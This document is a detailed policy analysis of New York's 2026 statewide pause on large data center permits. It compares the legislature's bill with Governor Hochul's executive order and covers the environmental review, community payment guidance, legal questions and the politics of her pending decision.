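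A pause could do lasting harm if demand for data centers fell before it ended. Senator Krueger sees that possibility as a reason to wait, warning in comments to Construction Owners about the February bill that a bubble could burst and leave utility customers with huge costs. If demand did collapse, the state would have missed some construction work and tax revenue but avoided building power lines for data centers that closed early.

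The bill's permanent rules may deter developers more than the freeze does. Cuddy & Feder expect the bill to create an "extraordinarily difficult siting and construction environment" for most large data centers. The uncertain yearly charge for higher power prices would be one deterrent. The industry also seems to object more to the permanent rules than to the freeze. Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told Campbell that it supports Hochul's approach over the bill. Its president called the governor's position "pretty moderate", although her order also lasts a year.

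### Setting terms before projects arrive

Supporters argue that a pause would improve the state's bargaining position. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, complains that technology companies have negotiated in secret for large public benefits and left residents with the costs. The group's *Economic Liberties Applauds New York State Data Center Moratorium* (2026) presents the governor's order as a remedy. NY Renews said when the bill passed that data centers offer limited benefits to working people.

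Blakeman's alternative of local deals would give towns more freedom but less leverage, because a developer can make towns compete for its project. Common state terms would prevent New York towns from undercutting one another, but other states could still undercut New York. Some local governments bargain well without common terms. Gardner (2026), in *Massive data center wins local tax break*, reports that a developer asked Saline Township, Michigan, for a $147 million tax break and got one about one-ninth as large. The developer had already chosen its site, which made it harder to threaten to leave.

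At the $1 million in local benefits per megawatt in New York's guidance, Stream would owe $500 million, about as much as the disputed estimate of its payments over 30 years. That is only 2.6 percent of the project's announced cost, so Stream might well accept it. If it took a year's pause to secure those terms, the gain would far exceed the $11 million cost of the delay. But the state issued this guidance without the bill, and it could make the terms binding without halting permits. The bargaining argument therefore supports statewide terms more clearly than it supports the freeze.

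### The pace of AI

Some people worry mainly about how the pause would affect AI. Blakeman says it could stifle AI innovation. Brookings describes a broader argument that the United States cannot give up AI infrastructure to foreign rivals and that pausing construction would surrender its lead. China is the rival people usually have in mind. Jay Neveloff, a real estate lawyer at HSF Kramer, says the market for data centers cannot be stopped and that states that obstruct it will be left behind, according to Commercial Observer's *New York Enacting Nation’s First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

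Others want to slow AI down. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill to pause large AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. New York's bill has a different purpose. It would treat a bank's computers the same as an AI company's, and it sets no conditions on AI models.

New York is too small a part of the industry for its pause to have much effect on the pace of AI. A 500 MW data center running constantly would use 4.4 million MWh a year, about 1 percent of what Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects the country's data centers to use in 2028. The business groups' argument also weakens the China argument, because if a developer moves from Genesee County to Ohio, the United States keeps the computing power even though New York loses the jobs. A state pause would also do little for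 people who want to slow AI unless many other states or Congress joined in. It could even increase emissions, since many of the places a developer might choose instead burn more gas and coal than upstate New York.

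## The governor's executive order of July 2026

New York has had a statewide pause on large data centers since July 14, 2026, when Governor Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, a set of instructions to state agencies. Some press reports mistakenly say she signed the legislature's bill that day, possibly because of headlines such as Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

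### What the order stops

The order directs DEC to set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a data center of 50 MW or more. A permit is discretionary if DEC has to weigh the application and can refuse it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists certain wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among those the order may affect. The bill would also cover registrations and other approvals that DEC grants more or less automatically.

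The order's threshold applies to data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 MW, according to Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A developer therefore can't avoid the pause by promising to run a 70 MW site at 45 MW. The order also treats facilities on adjoining sites as one data center, but the bill adds facilities together only if they have common owners or managers. If the order has no such condition, it could stop two unrelated companies from each building a 30 MW facility on neighboring lots.

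Developers whose applications DEC had declared complete before July 14 can go ahead. Under the state's environmental review rules, an application is normally incomplete until the lead agency has either found that the project will do no significant harm or accepted a draft environmental impact statement. A developer whose town planning board had done neither by July probably could not have qualified, however early it applied.

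The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including quantum and biomedical computing. DLA Piper notes that the exemption covers Empire AI, the research consortium that Hochul launched. The exemption depends on a site's purpose, so it does little to limit the site's effects on neighbors. A 60 MW university computing center needs about as much cooling and backup power as a 60 MW commercial one.

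Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that towns can keep issuing their own permits and that a project needing only local approval can continue. This could be a significant gap. In November, 24 groups including Earthjustice told the PSC that even the largest data centers can avoid state permits, depending on where and how developers build them. The groups want the state to consider a mandatory permit for every new or expanding data center, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). Neither the order nor the bill would create one.

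### The four test projects under the order

The four invented projects used earlier to test the bill's freeze get different results under the order.

| Project | Would the bill's freeze apply? | Does the order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New 15 MW data center | No | No |
| New 30 MW data center | Yes | No |
| 60 MW data center already under construction | No | Yes, if it needs a discretionary DEC permit and its application was incomplete on July 14 |
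| 100 MW expansion of a data center with DEC permits | Unclear | Yes, on the same conditions |

A 30 MW project can proceed for now. But the law firm Foley & Lardner warns that a developer who designs a project to stay below 50 MW could still face a 20 MW threshold if Hochul and the legislature reach a compromise.

The order is narrower than the bill overall, but it is stricter for developers who started building before getting every permit, because it has no exemption for construction already under way. The 60 MW project therefore does worse under the order. If its owner had put off getting the air permit for the backup generators, it could finish the building and then be unable to install them.

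The order explicitly covers expansions, so the 100 MW expansion is easier to classify than it is under the bill. The owner could still renew the permits for its existing buildings, because a renewal involves neither construction nor expansion. Smaller additions are harder to classify. If an owner added 15 MW to a 40 MW site, DEC would probably count the full 55 MW.

### When the pause ends

The pause ends when the Department of Public Service submits a final generic environmental impact statement on data centers and a findings statement. Hochul's announcement, reprinted in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers Launched by Governor*, says the work "will take up to a year". Lawyers at Phillips Lytle and Foley & Lardner found no deadline for it in the order. The law firm Anderson Kill reports a 12-month limit, but may have confused this with the deadline for a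 separate report on water withdrawal rules, which the Department of Environmental Conservation must deliver within 12 months.

Phillips Lytle expects the lack of a deadline to create uncertainty for developers, who have to tell lenders and customers when a site will open. DEC could start issuing permits in March 2027 if the department finished that month, but developers would still be waiting in 2028 if the department was still answering comments then.

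Having no fixed end date also gives the order's pause an advantage over the bill's. The bill would let DEC resume issuing permits six months before its study was due, whereas the order requires the state to finish its review first. Developers therefore have a reason to help the state finish it.

New York has paused permits during a study before. In December 2010, Governor David Paterson vetoed a bill to suspend new permits for hydraulic fracturing, which extracts gas by cracking rock with pressurized fluid. He instead issued a narrower order that paused permits for large horizontal wells until DEC completed an environmental review. DEC had started that review in 2008 and finished it in 2015, when it banned the practice. Hochul wants data centers to go ahead under stricter rules, so a delay that long is unlikely, but nothing in her order would prevent it.

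The data center review is still at an early stage. On September 17, the PSC published a draft scope, which lists the subjects the impact statement will cover. It also formally found that its proposals could do significant environmental harm, which requires a full impact statement. Comments were due on October 20, but the PSC extended the deadline to November 4, according to NRDC's *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*. The public therefore had about seven weeks to comment, instead of the 120 days that 56 legislators had requested. When Earthjustice asked for a second technical conference on November 16, in a statement published by readMedia, it still referred to the scope as a draft.

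| Remaining step | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Final scope | The PSC revises the list of subjects after reading the comments |
| Draft impact statement | Staff and consultants study the effects and possible ways to reduce them |
| Public comment and hearing | At least 30 days for comments on the draft |
| Final impact statement | Staff respond to the comments and revise the draft |
| Findings statement | Conclusions, at least ten days after the final statement |

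To finish by July 14, 2027, the department would have to publish the draft by early June at the latest. March or April is more realistic, since it has to answer the comments. That leaves three or four months after early December for most of the research. The department could finish the research in that time by relying on existing studies, but it would have little time to collect new data on water, noise or pollution.

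### What the review would measure

The draft scope includes groundwater, floodplains, wildlife, farmland, historic sites, traffic, odor, lighting, public health and community character, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs*. But NRDC, a national environmental group, and the 24 groups that wrote to the PSC call the scope too narrow.

Much of this disagreement is over what the state should compare data centers with. An impact statement compares a proposal with a "no action" case, meaning what would happen without the proposal. The groups say the PSC's no-action case assumes that companies will keep building data centers without new safeguards. The review would then measure only the effects of new connection and cost rules.

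If new data centers would use 10 million gallons of water a day whether or not the PSC changed its rules, the rules would have no effect on water use compared with the PSC's no-action case. Compared with a New York that built no more data centers, the effect would be 10 million gallons a day. The groups want the second comparison because Hochul presented the pause as a chance to understand the harm from data centers themselves.

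The PSC can reasonably argue that it regulates utilities and cannot ban data centers, so it could not choose a future without new ones. But the order asks for a study of data centers' construction and operation, and the PSC could easily include both comparisons.

The groups also complain that the draft does not explain what DEC and the Department of Health will do, although those agencies know more than the PSC about air, water and disease. New York City, more mildly, asked the PSC to clarify the scope so that the review would cover the full range of possible large loads and their combined effects.

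The scope of the generic environmental impact statement matters because agencies may not have to prepare another environmental review for a later project that meets the statement's conditions. That would save developers time and spare small towns a great deal of work, but it could also mean that nobody examines a problem the statewide review handled badly. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation's lawsuit over STAMP, where the generic statement dated from 2012, raised a similar concern.

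Assemblymember Kelles warned in a release published by the New York State Senate that questions left out of the final scope "may never receive the scrutiny they deserve". The state's rules allow late additions, but people who propose one have to explain why they didn't raise it earlier. The claim in the release that nothing outside the scope can be part of the review is therefore too strong.

### One million dollars per megawatt

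The order gave Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, 60 days to write guidance for towns negotiating with data center developers. The agency published an outline the day Hochul signed the order and the final version, the Community Investment Framework, on September 15. It recommends that local governments seek at least $1 million for each megawatt of utility demand, according to Ward (2026), in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. Hope Knight, the agency's president, said the reason for asking developers to pay is that data centers "are not major local job generators".

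The outline lets towns spend the money on almost any public purpose, including roads, parks, libraries, housing, child care and fire stations. It also covers noise, lighting, local hiring and public reporting. Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) notes that the recommended payment is much higher than developers usually agree to.

In a small town like Lansing, a 300 MW data center would owe $300 million, or about $27,000 per resident. A town can easily use that much money to build more than it can afford to run. The framework advises towns to plan for maintenance costs and for the possibility that the owner abandons the site (Morales, 2026, *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million*).

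Morales also reports that the proposal could bring towns more than $9 billion. Developers would have to build more than 9,000 MW to reach that total, about three quarters of the nearly 12,000 MW of requests cited in the order. Towns would get less than $3 billion under NYISO's forecast of at most 2,880 MW of large loads by 2040, even if every project were a data center and every town got the full amount.

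Towns may not get the full amount, because the framework is only guidance. Hodgson Russ could not tell from the outline whether the state would ever make it part of its regulations. A town that refused a permit until the developer paid could also be sued. The US Supreme Court has held that payments required for a land-use permit must be connected to a project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A flat $1 million per megawatt for child care or museums would be hard to justify under that rule. A town would have a stronger legal position if it asked for the money in return for a tax break, which it does not have to give.

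Some groups disagree about who should benefit. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany argues in *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that the money should go to projects that reduce harm to the whole community, instead of "goodies to buy off individual residents". The Building Decarbonization Coalition wants the framework to cover home energy upgrades. These upgrades could satisfy both groups if they reduced demand on the local grid, but a town would have to choose them for that purpose.

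The framework will not help a developer in a town that does not want a data center. Hochul said in October that data centers "will only go in communities that want them", according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026). She was visiting Dutchess County, where the town of East Fishkill had unanimously adopted a three-year moratorium after a proposal for a 1,000 MW data center. At the recommended rate, the developer would have owed about $1 billion. The order gives towns no new power to refuse a project, so Hochul's promise depends on their existing zoning powers.

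### Power costs, taxes and the September measures

The order's instructions on electricity costs are much looser than the bill's. The Department of Public Service has to "consider" a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which data centers would pay into. The fund could collect money for grid equipment before utilities build it, help pay for new clean power, and run an insurance pool against projects that fail. The order also set up a working group on grid connections and required the companies that own transmission lines to report within 90 days on how they study large loads.

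An insurance pool would protect other customers when a developer drops out, a problem the bill handles poorly. Suppose ten developers each need $50 million of utility equipment and each pays $5 million into a pool. If one dropped out, the pool's $50 million would cover the loss, and other customers would pay nothing. But if demand for AI fell and five dropped out together, the losses would be $250 million and the pool would hold only $50 million. Individual deposits would protect customers better, because each developer's deposit could cover its own equipment.

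The department will also consider requiring data centers to pay for new clean power plants. Such a requirement could reduce emissions more than the bill's renewable standard, which a data center could meet by buying power from an existing dam. But the order sets no percentage or date. In October, Hochul said the PSC was developing rules under which data centers would supply their own energy or pay a premium for power from the grid. She gave no rates or starting date.

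Hochul also plans to ask the legislature to repeal sales tax exemptions for "massive" data centers. She can't repeal them by executive order. According to *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says* (Khalifeh, 2026), she has committed to passing a law in the next session that would end all sales tax abatements for data centers. That promise is broader, since repealing the exemptions only for "massive" data centers would let smaller ones keep theirs.

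The repeal's effect will also depend on which exemptions it covers. New York exempts some data center equipment from sales tax statewide, and county development agencies can grant further exemptions to projects they support. A law that repealed only the statewide exemption might not affect a project like Stream's, which is seeking its tax breaks from the Genesee County agency.

Repeal would also leave cheap power in place. Khalifeh describes a Reinvent Albany report that found at least $321 million in subsidies for 11 data centers in Rockland County since 2013, or $1.078 million for each of 298 jobs. Part of this was low-cost electricity from the New York Power Authority. According to the report, the data centers paid $12.88 per MWh, while the average household paid $244. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because household rates include the cost of neighborhood wires that a data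 center does not use. Even so, electricity that cheap could be worth more to an operator over time than a tax exemption.

On September 21, Hochul announced further transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements for data center developers and operators, according to *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026). The requirements seem to be connected to the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of advanced AI models. Reporting rules could give the state and the public more information about how companies operate, but they would not change which projects the July order delays.

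### How the order and the bill compare

| | Executive order | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center paused | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Approvals paused | Discretionary DEC permits | Almost all DEC approvals |
| Projects that can proceed | Those with applications complete before July 14, 2026 | Those under construction when the bill takes effect |
| Length of the pause | Until the state completes its review, which Hochul expects within a year | One year from her signature |
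| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, medical care, education and research | Similar, according to DLA Piper |
| Study | Impact statement, finished before permits resume | DEC report, due six months after permits can resume |
| Electricity rates | The state considers a fund and other charges | A separate class pays all its costs, including higher power prices |
| Renewable power | The state considers requiring new clean power | One third from 2030, rising to 90 percent from 2040 |
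| Host communities | Guidance of $1 million per megawatt | Required program, with amounts that the PSC sets |
| Labor | Guidance favors prevailing wages and union agreements | Prevailing wages, apprentices and American steel from 5 MW |
| Who can undo it | The governor, at any time | The legislature, by passing another law |

DLA Piper's reading of the bill's exemptions may be generous, since a private university might not qualify.

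For projects in NYISO's queue, the two pauses have similar reach, because requests below 50 MW make up less than 2 percent of the total demand. The bigger difference is that the bill would also require a new rate class, a renewable standard and a wage rule for data centers. Apart from its pause, the order mostly directs agencies to study or consider measures or to write advice, so the state could carry out every instruction in it without adopting any of those three.

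The order is also easier to change than the bill would be. Hochul or a later governor could raise the threshold, exempt a project or end the pause with a signature, while repealing the bill would take a vote of both houses and normally the governor's signature. The order's flexibility could be useful if the review showed that some designs do little harm, but it would also give any developer with a large project on hold a reason to lobby the state.

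### Whether a governor can do this alone

New York's governor can direct executive agencies but cannot make law. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, has applied this limit in several cases. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), it struck down an order that made many state employees disclose their finances and restricted their political activities, because the governor had gone beyond what the legislature had enacted. In *Clark v. Cuomo* (1985), it upheld an order that set up a voter registration program in state offices, because the program carried out an existing state policy.

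Hochul's lawyers would probably rely on the second case. The State Environmental Quality Review Act already requires agencies to study serious environmental effects before they approve a project, and the order applies that principle to a whole industry. Because the bill is not yet law, the order doesn't contradict it, even though the legislature chose a lower threshold.

A developer's best argument comes from the Uniform Procedures Act, which generally gives DEC 15 days to decide whether a permit application is complete. If DEC does not respond in time, the application counts as complete. DEC then normally has 90 days to decide on a major project if it holds no hearing. If DEC misses that deadline, applicants for many permits can demand a decision, and they get the permit automatically if DEC does not answer within five working days. A governor cannot cancel these deadlines by executive order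 outside a declared disaster.

In most cases DEC has a good answer, which is that the project's own environmental review is unfinished, so its application is incomplete and the deadline for a decision has not started to run. That would not work against the owner of the half-built 60 MW data center, whose review must have been finished before construction began. This owner would also have spent a lot of money and might need only one more permit. It could file an Article 78 petition asking a judge to make DEC process its application, without challenging the rest of the executive order.

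The exemptions are another possible weakness. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the Court of Appeals struck down a state health council's limits on indoor smoking, partly because the council had made exceptions for economic and social reasons unrelated to health. A developer could point out that diesel generators pollute as much at a factory's data center as at a commercial one. But a court would probably allow Hochul more discretion, because she has told an agency to wait for a study, while the council had written permanent rules for private businesses.

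Foley & Lardner reports that lawyers have compared the order with Hochul's changes to congestion pricing, New York City's toll on driving into Manhattan. The comparison is loose because the legislature had already approved the toll when she paused it in June 2024. Opponents of the pause sued, and a judge refused to dismiss their case. Hochul then revived the toll at a lower price before the court decided whether she had exceeded her powers.

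A challenge to the data center order could end the same way, because the pause might be over before the courts rule. Developers might also hesitate to sue a state whose permits they still need. Supporters of fracking did sue over the long review of gas drilling, but in 2014 an Albany judge dismissed the cases because the landowners and the trustee of a bankrupt gas company lacked standing. A data center developer with a finished application might have a better claim to standing, though most of the projects on hold are not that far along.

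### Reactions to the order

Among industry groups, the Data Center Coalition and NetChoice criticized the order, while Tech:NYC preferred it to the bill. A year's delay probably costs Tech:NYC's members less than permanent rules on power prices, renewable energy and wages. Amazon, Meta and Google did not immediately respond to Ward's questions about the payments the state recommended in September, and Microsoft declined to comment.

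Environmental groups generally support the pause and are now focusing on the review. Liz Moran of Earthjustice said in November that Hochul "did the right thing" by imposing the pause, but that her administration's plans for the review "miss the mark". These groups have an interest in a broad review, which would take longer and prolong the pause, while developers have an interest in a narrower, quicker one. The PSC has to satisfy both before DEC can issue permits again.

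Legislators welcomed the order but did not accept it as a substitute for their bill. Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, called it "a step in the right direction" and was encouraged that the pause would last until the state finished its review. Phillips Lytle describes the order as the result of discussions between Hochul and the legislature, but two weeks later lawmakers still wanted a role in setting the rules, according to French (2026), in *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*. *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) reports that in late August Senator Gonzalez was urging Hochul to sign the bill as well, because its restrictions are broader and start at 20 MW.

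## The governor's decision on the bill

Six months after both houses passed the bill, Governor Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it. On December 2, Dalban described it as still on its way to her desk. By then Hochul had imposed her own pause, campaigned on it and won another term, so she mostly has to decide whether she wants the bill's other provisions.

### Where the bill stands

An early September copy of the Assembly bill's record on PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, shows no action after June 4. The official record still listed the bill as passed but unsigned on November 10, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026).

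The day after the election, 388 of the year's 759 bills were still pending, including this one, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). In early October, King (2026), in *Hochul has yet to act on more than half the bills*, had attributed the delay to a cumbersome process and election-year political considerations.

Hochul then called up 61 bills, several of them controversial, and finished with them on November 23. She signed 40 and vetoed 21 (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). The data center bill cannot have been among them, since it had still not reached her nine days later. She had acted on 371 bills by early November, but her first confirmed veto of the year came on November 20. Bills she leaves until late in the year therefore seem much more likely to be vetoed, although a one-in-three veto rate for one batch is only a rough guide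 to any single bill.

Hochul could repeat an objection from one of the vetoes. She rejected a bill that would have stopped utilities from charging customers for some legal and insurance costs, because those costs were "not entirely under their control". The data center bill mostly avoids that problem by letting utilities recover what they spend on data centers. But it would block any rate change until a utility proposed the new data center class, so the utility might have to absorb rising costs while it prepared the proposal.

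If the legislature delivered the bill on Saturday, December 19, the ten-day limit that Greenberg Traurig describes would run out on New Year's Eve.

### From resisting a pause to ordering one

In May, Hochul ruled out an outright moratorium but said she was looking at the issue "intensely". She was considering "not a statewide approach necessarily", Bloomberg Government reported. On June 3, the day before the vote, she said at an event in Brooklyn that she would consider the one-year moratorium knowing that "the status quo can't continue", according to Newsday. She also wanted the state to benefit more from any data centers it hosted.

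Pressure on Hochul grew after the bill passed. On July 10, Liz Moran of Earthjustice complained that "platitudes about protecting ratepayers" were not enough and that Hochul had taken no real action since raising the subject in January. Four days later, Hochul signed the executive order. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

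Hochul's staff said she chose an order to move as quickly as possible while she kept working with the legislature, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Speed only partly explains the choice, because the bill takes effect on signature and Hochul could have asked for it in June and had a broader pause in force weeks earlier. She would then have had to accept its rules on rates, renewable power and wages as written or agree on changes first, and the order let her start a pause without doing either.

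Her other aims changed much less. In May, as in October, she wanted data centers to cover their energy costs without raising other people's bills. She also still talks about local control, and the order does not change towns' zoning powers. She reversed her position on whether the state should stop issuing its own permits in the meantime.

### The election and the polls

Hochul campaigned on the pause in the fall, while her opponent, Bruce Blakeman, was against it. She beat him on November 3, and City & State called her win a landslide in *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*.

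Senator Gonzalez argued in a television interview on November 9 that the election results strengthened the case for more safeguards. The results are weak evidence of public support for the bill. Voters chose between a governor who had paused large data centers by executive order and a challenger who objected to the pause. Neither candidate ran on signing the bill, and voters had many other reasons to prefer one or the other.

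The Siena Research Institute polled New Yorkers in August and September, after the order, and Quinnipiac University polled them in October. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but only 2 percent of likely voters named data centers as their top issue. If six million people voted, that would be about 120,000 voters, far too few to produce a landslide.

The 2 percent probably understates how much voters care about the subject, because each can name only one top issue. Someone worried about a data center's effect on electricity bills might well answer "the cost of living". Still, the two figures together suggest that Hochul gained some goodwill from the order and would lose few votes over the details of the bill. Support for a pause is also weak evidence of support for the bill's permanent rules, such as the renewable power standard or the yearly price adjustment,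 which most people have probably never heard of.

### The campaign for her signature

Food & Water Watch organized the first large appeal, a July 13 letter from more than 100 groups. The signers included the NAACP New York State Conference, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ Groups to Gov. Hochul* (2026). Food & Water Watch said in its release that the bill would make New York the first state to enact "a complete temporary halt" to data center development. This overstates the bill, which would freeze only DEC approvals and exempt projects already under construction. In the letter, the groups asked Hochul to sign the bill "immediately", but the next day she signed the order instead.

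The order gave New York a pause, the campaign's simplest demand, so supporters put more weight on the rest of the bill. A Food & Water Watch petition called the order "a huge step forward" but the bill "an even stronger measure", citing the bill's studies, public hearings and other regulations. In an August newsletter published by the New York State Assembly, Assemblymember Kelles described the bill to constituents as the state's first broad set of rules for large data centers and said it drew on three of her own bills.

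Much of the campaign took place near proposed or existing data centers. News 12's *Calls grow in Rockland for Gov. Hochul to sign Responsible Data Center* (2026) reports that county officials, state lawmakers and activists called for Hochul's signature on August 6 in Rockland County, which already has a cluster of subsidized data centers. On August 11, Gonzalez announced a statewide tour called "NY Fights AI Data Centers" (New York State Senate, 2026). *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) reports that about 200 people rallied at Salt Point Natural Area in Lansing, the town where TeraWulf wants to build. By early November, Lansing was moving toward a ban on data centers, and TeraWulf had taken the town to court over records requests.

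The appeals resumed as soon as the election was over. NYPIRG listed the bill among those that deserved approval. NY Renews' *Gov Hochul* (2026) congratulated the governor on winning and asked supporters to write to her about this bill and two others, on plug-in solar panels and deaths from extreme heat. Gonzalez spoke about data centers at a church in Rochester on November 10. On December 2, more than 100 people joined Gonzalez in New York City to call on Hochul to sign the bill, according to a Food & Water Watch release carried by Targeted News Service.

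The campaign has kept the bill in the news, but Hochul has not yet made a public commitment. Turnout has been modest for a statewide campaign. Support in the legislature probably helps the campaign more, since the bill passed with more votes than it needed and its sponsors will still be negotiating with Hochul next year.

### The lobbying against it

The construction unions are harder for Hochul to ignore than the technology industry because they are often allies of Democrats. Ed Nadeau, whose pipe trades union objects only to the freeze, told Dalban that members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers. "We want these jobs," he said. According to News From The States, Gonzalez counters that data centers cost a lot to build and run for the number of jobs they create.

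Republican legislators repeated the unions' arguments during the debate and added that Democrats were taking control away from local governments. Assemblymember Paul Bologna, who represents part of the Buffalo area, warned that other states were "actively recruiting" the development New York was rejecting. The Business Council of New York State objects more to the permanent rules, which it calls "expansive and unworkable mandates".

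These opponents want different things, which gives Hochul room to bargain. Dropping the freeze but keeping the wage rules would address most of the unions' complaint and little of the Business Council's. If she kept the freeze and dropped the permanent rules, the bill would add almost nothing to her order, and the unions would lose the part they like. Her order already pauses the largest projects, so a veto would not bring that work back for union members, while signing the bill would guarantee them prevailing wages when construction resumes.

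### Three possible outcomes

| | She signs the bill unchanged | She signs it with a chapter amendment | She vetoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 30 MW data center | No new DEC approvals for a year | Depends on the threshold they agree on | Can seek permits now |
| New 100 MW data center | Both pauses apply | The two pauses could become one | Only the order's pause applies |
| Electricity rates | Separate class, with a yearly price adjustment | Could include the premium price Hochul wants | The PSC decides |
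| Host communities | Required payments, in amounts the PSC sets | Could set $1 million per megawatt | Towns negotiate, using state guidance |
| Renewable power and wages | Required from 5 MW | Open to negotiation | No new requirements |

### If she signs the bill as it passed

If Hochul signed the bill, developers of data centers of 50 MW or more would be subject to both pauses, and the stricter rule would apply where they differ. Under the order, a developer whose permit applications were complete before July 14 can get its DEC permits now. The bill text published by the New York State Senate has no such exemption. If that developer had not started construction when Hochul signed the bill, it would have to wait a year for any permit it still lacked.

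Signing would also extend the wait for other large projects. If Hochul signed on December 20 and the state finished the order's review in July 2027, the order's pause would end that month, but the bill's would last until December. If the review ran into 2028, the bill's pause would end first and the order would keep the largest projects on hold.

The smaller projects that only the bill would freeze matter less because they make up little of NYISO's queue. Signing the bill would have most of its effect through the permanent rules, which would bind utilities, the PSC and existing data centers even if the freeze delayed no projects.

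The state would also have to write two overlapping studies, DEC's report and the environmental review that the order requires. The agencies could share data, but each study has its own purpose and round of public comments.

The bill would also benefit Hochul by giving the state's pause a basis in statute for a year. A developer could then no longer stop most of the delay by proving that she had exceeded her powers.

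### If she asks for changes

Gonzalez expects chapter amendments. At least five of the 40 bills Hochul signed in the November batch came with an agreement to make them. That share is small, but most bills are much less contentious than this one.

The closest precedent for Hochul's decision is the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI models. The legislature passed it in June 2025 over the technology industry's objections, and Hochul signed it that December after negotiating substantial changes. The final version cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. It kept the requirements that developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

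A similar deal on data centers might keep the separate rate class and the public hearings, raise the freeze's threshold to 50 MW, and soften the renewable standard or the yearly price adjustment. It could also include requirements Hochul has said she wants regardless, that data centers supply their own power or pay a premium for grid power, and that they pay the communities that host them. A premium set in advance would be easier to calculate than the bill's yearly adjustment. A payment of $1 million per megawatt could replace the unspecified amounts in the host community program, and putting it in law would remove some of the doubt about whether towns can demand it.

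Legislators have something to trade, because Hochul has promised to end sales tax breaks for data centers and cannot do that without them. She also has a strong position, because the order stays in force if the talks fail.

Timing would be more awkward than it was with the RAISE Act, which was not due to take effect until 90 days after Hochul signed it. The data center bill would take effect as soon as she signed it, and the original text would be law until it was amended, probably months later. During that time, DEC could not lawfully approve a new 30 MW data center, even if Hochul and the legislature had already agreed to exempt it. They could avoid the problem by passing the amendment in the first days of the January session.

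An amended bill seems most likely. Hochul supports the bill's main aims, and a deal would let her take credit for a permanent law as well as a temporary order. The RAISE Act is an imperfect guide, though, because she had no executive order on AI safety and so needed that bill more than she needs this one.

### If she vetoes it

A veto would leave the order in force, but data centers of 20 to 50 MW would not face any statewide pause. The PSC could still create a separate rate class on its own, but the renewable standard, the required payments to host communities and the wage rules would all need another bill. Governor Paterson made the same choice on fracking in 2010, when he vetoed a bill and issued an order instead.

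Hochul could argue that her order and the PSC's work make the bill unnecessary. That would be a reasonable argument for dropping the freeze but a weak one for dropping rules that no agency has yet adopted.

The legislature is unlikely to override a veto, since the June votes barely reached two-thirds of each house. Its term also ends with the year, so members would have to return to Albany in the last days of December to vote on an override. Without one, Gonzalez and Assemblymember Barrett would have to introduce a new bill in January and get it through both houses again. Greenberg Traurig expects the push for stricter rules to continue even after a veto.

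## How New York compares with Maine, New Jersey and other states

Governor Hochul's July order made New York the first state to pause approvals of large data centers statewide. New York's legislature was the second to pass a moratorium, after Maine's, which passed one in April 2026 that Governor Janet Mills vetoed. If Hochul signs New York's bill, the state will be the first to enact a statewide moratorium by law, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a July memo for North Dakota lawmakers.

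Foley & Lardner describe the New York governor's order as the first statewide freeze on discretionary environmental permits. *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* (Brown, 2026) overstates the order by calling it the country's first statewide "ban" on data centers. Oregon's governor ordered a similar pause in October.

| Measure | Approvals covered | Planned end | Status in early December 2026 |
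|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's bill | State and local permits | November 1, 2027 | Vetoed on April 24 |
| New York's bill | Almost all DEC approvals | One year after Hochul signs | Awaiting her decision |
| New York's executive order | Discretionary DEC permits | When the state finishes its review | In force since July 14 |
| Oregon's directive | Air and water pollution permits | July 2027 | In force since October 9 |

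### Maine's bill and the veto

Maine's bill, L.D. 307, set the same 20 MW threshold as New York's. Its pause would have lasted about 18 months from passage and stopped towns as well as state agencies from issuing permits, according to the veto message from the Maine governor's office (2026). Developers in Maine would have had to stop almost completely, while those in New York can keep seeking local approvals during either pause.

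Maine's bill would also have created a 13-member council to study where data centers should go. The council's report was due on February 1, 2027, nine months before permits could resume, so legislators would have had time to act on it. Under New York's bill, permits could resume before the state's own study was due.

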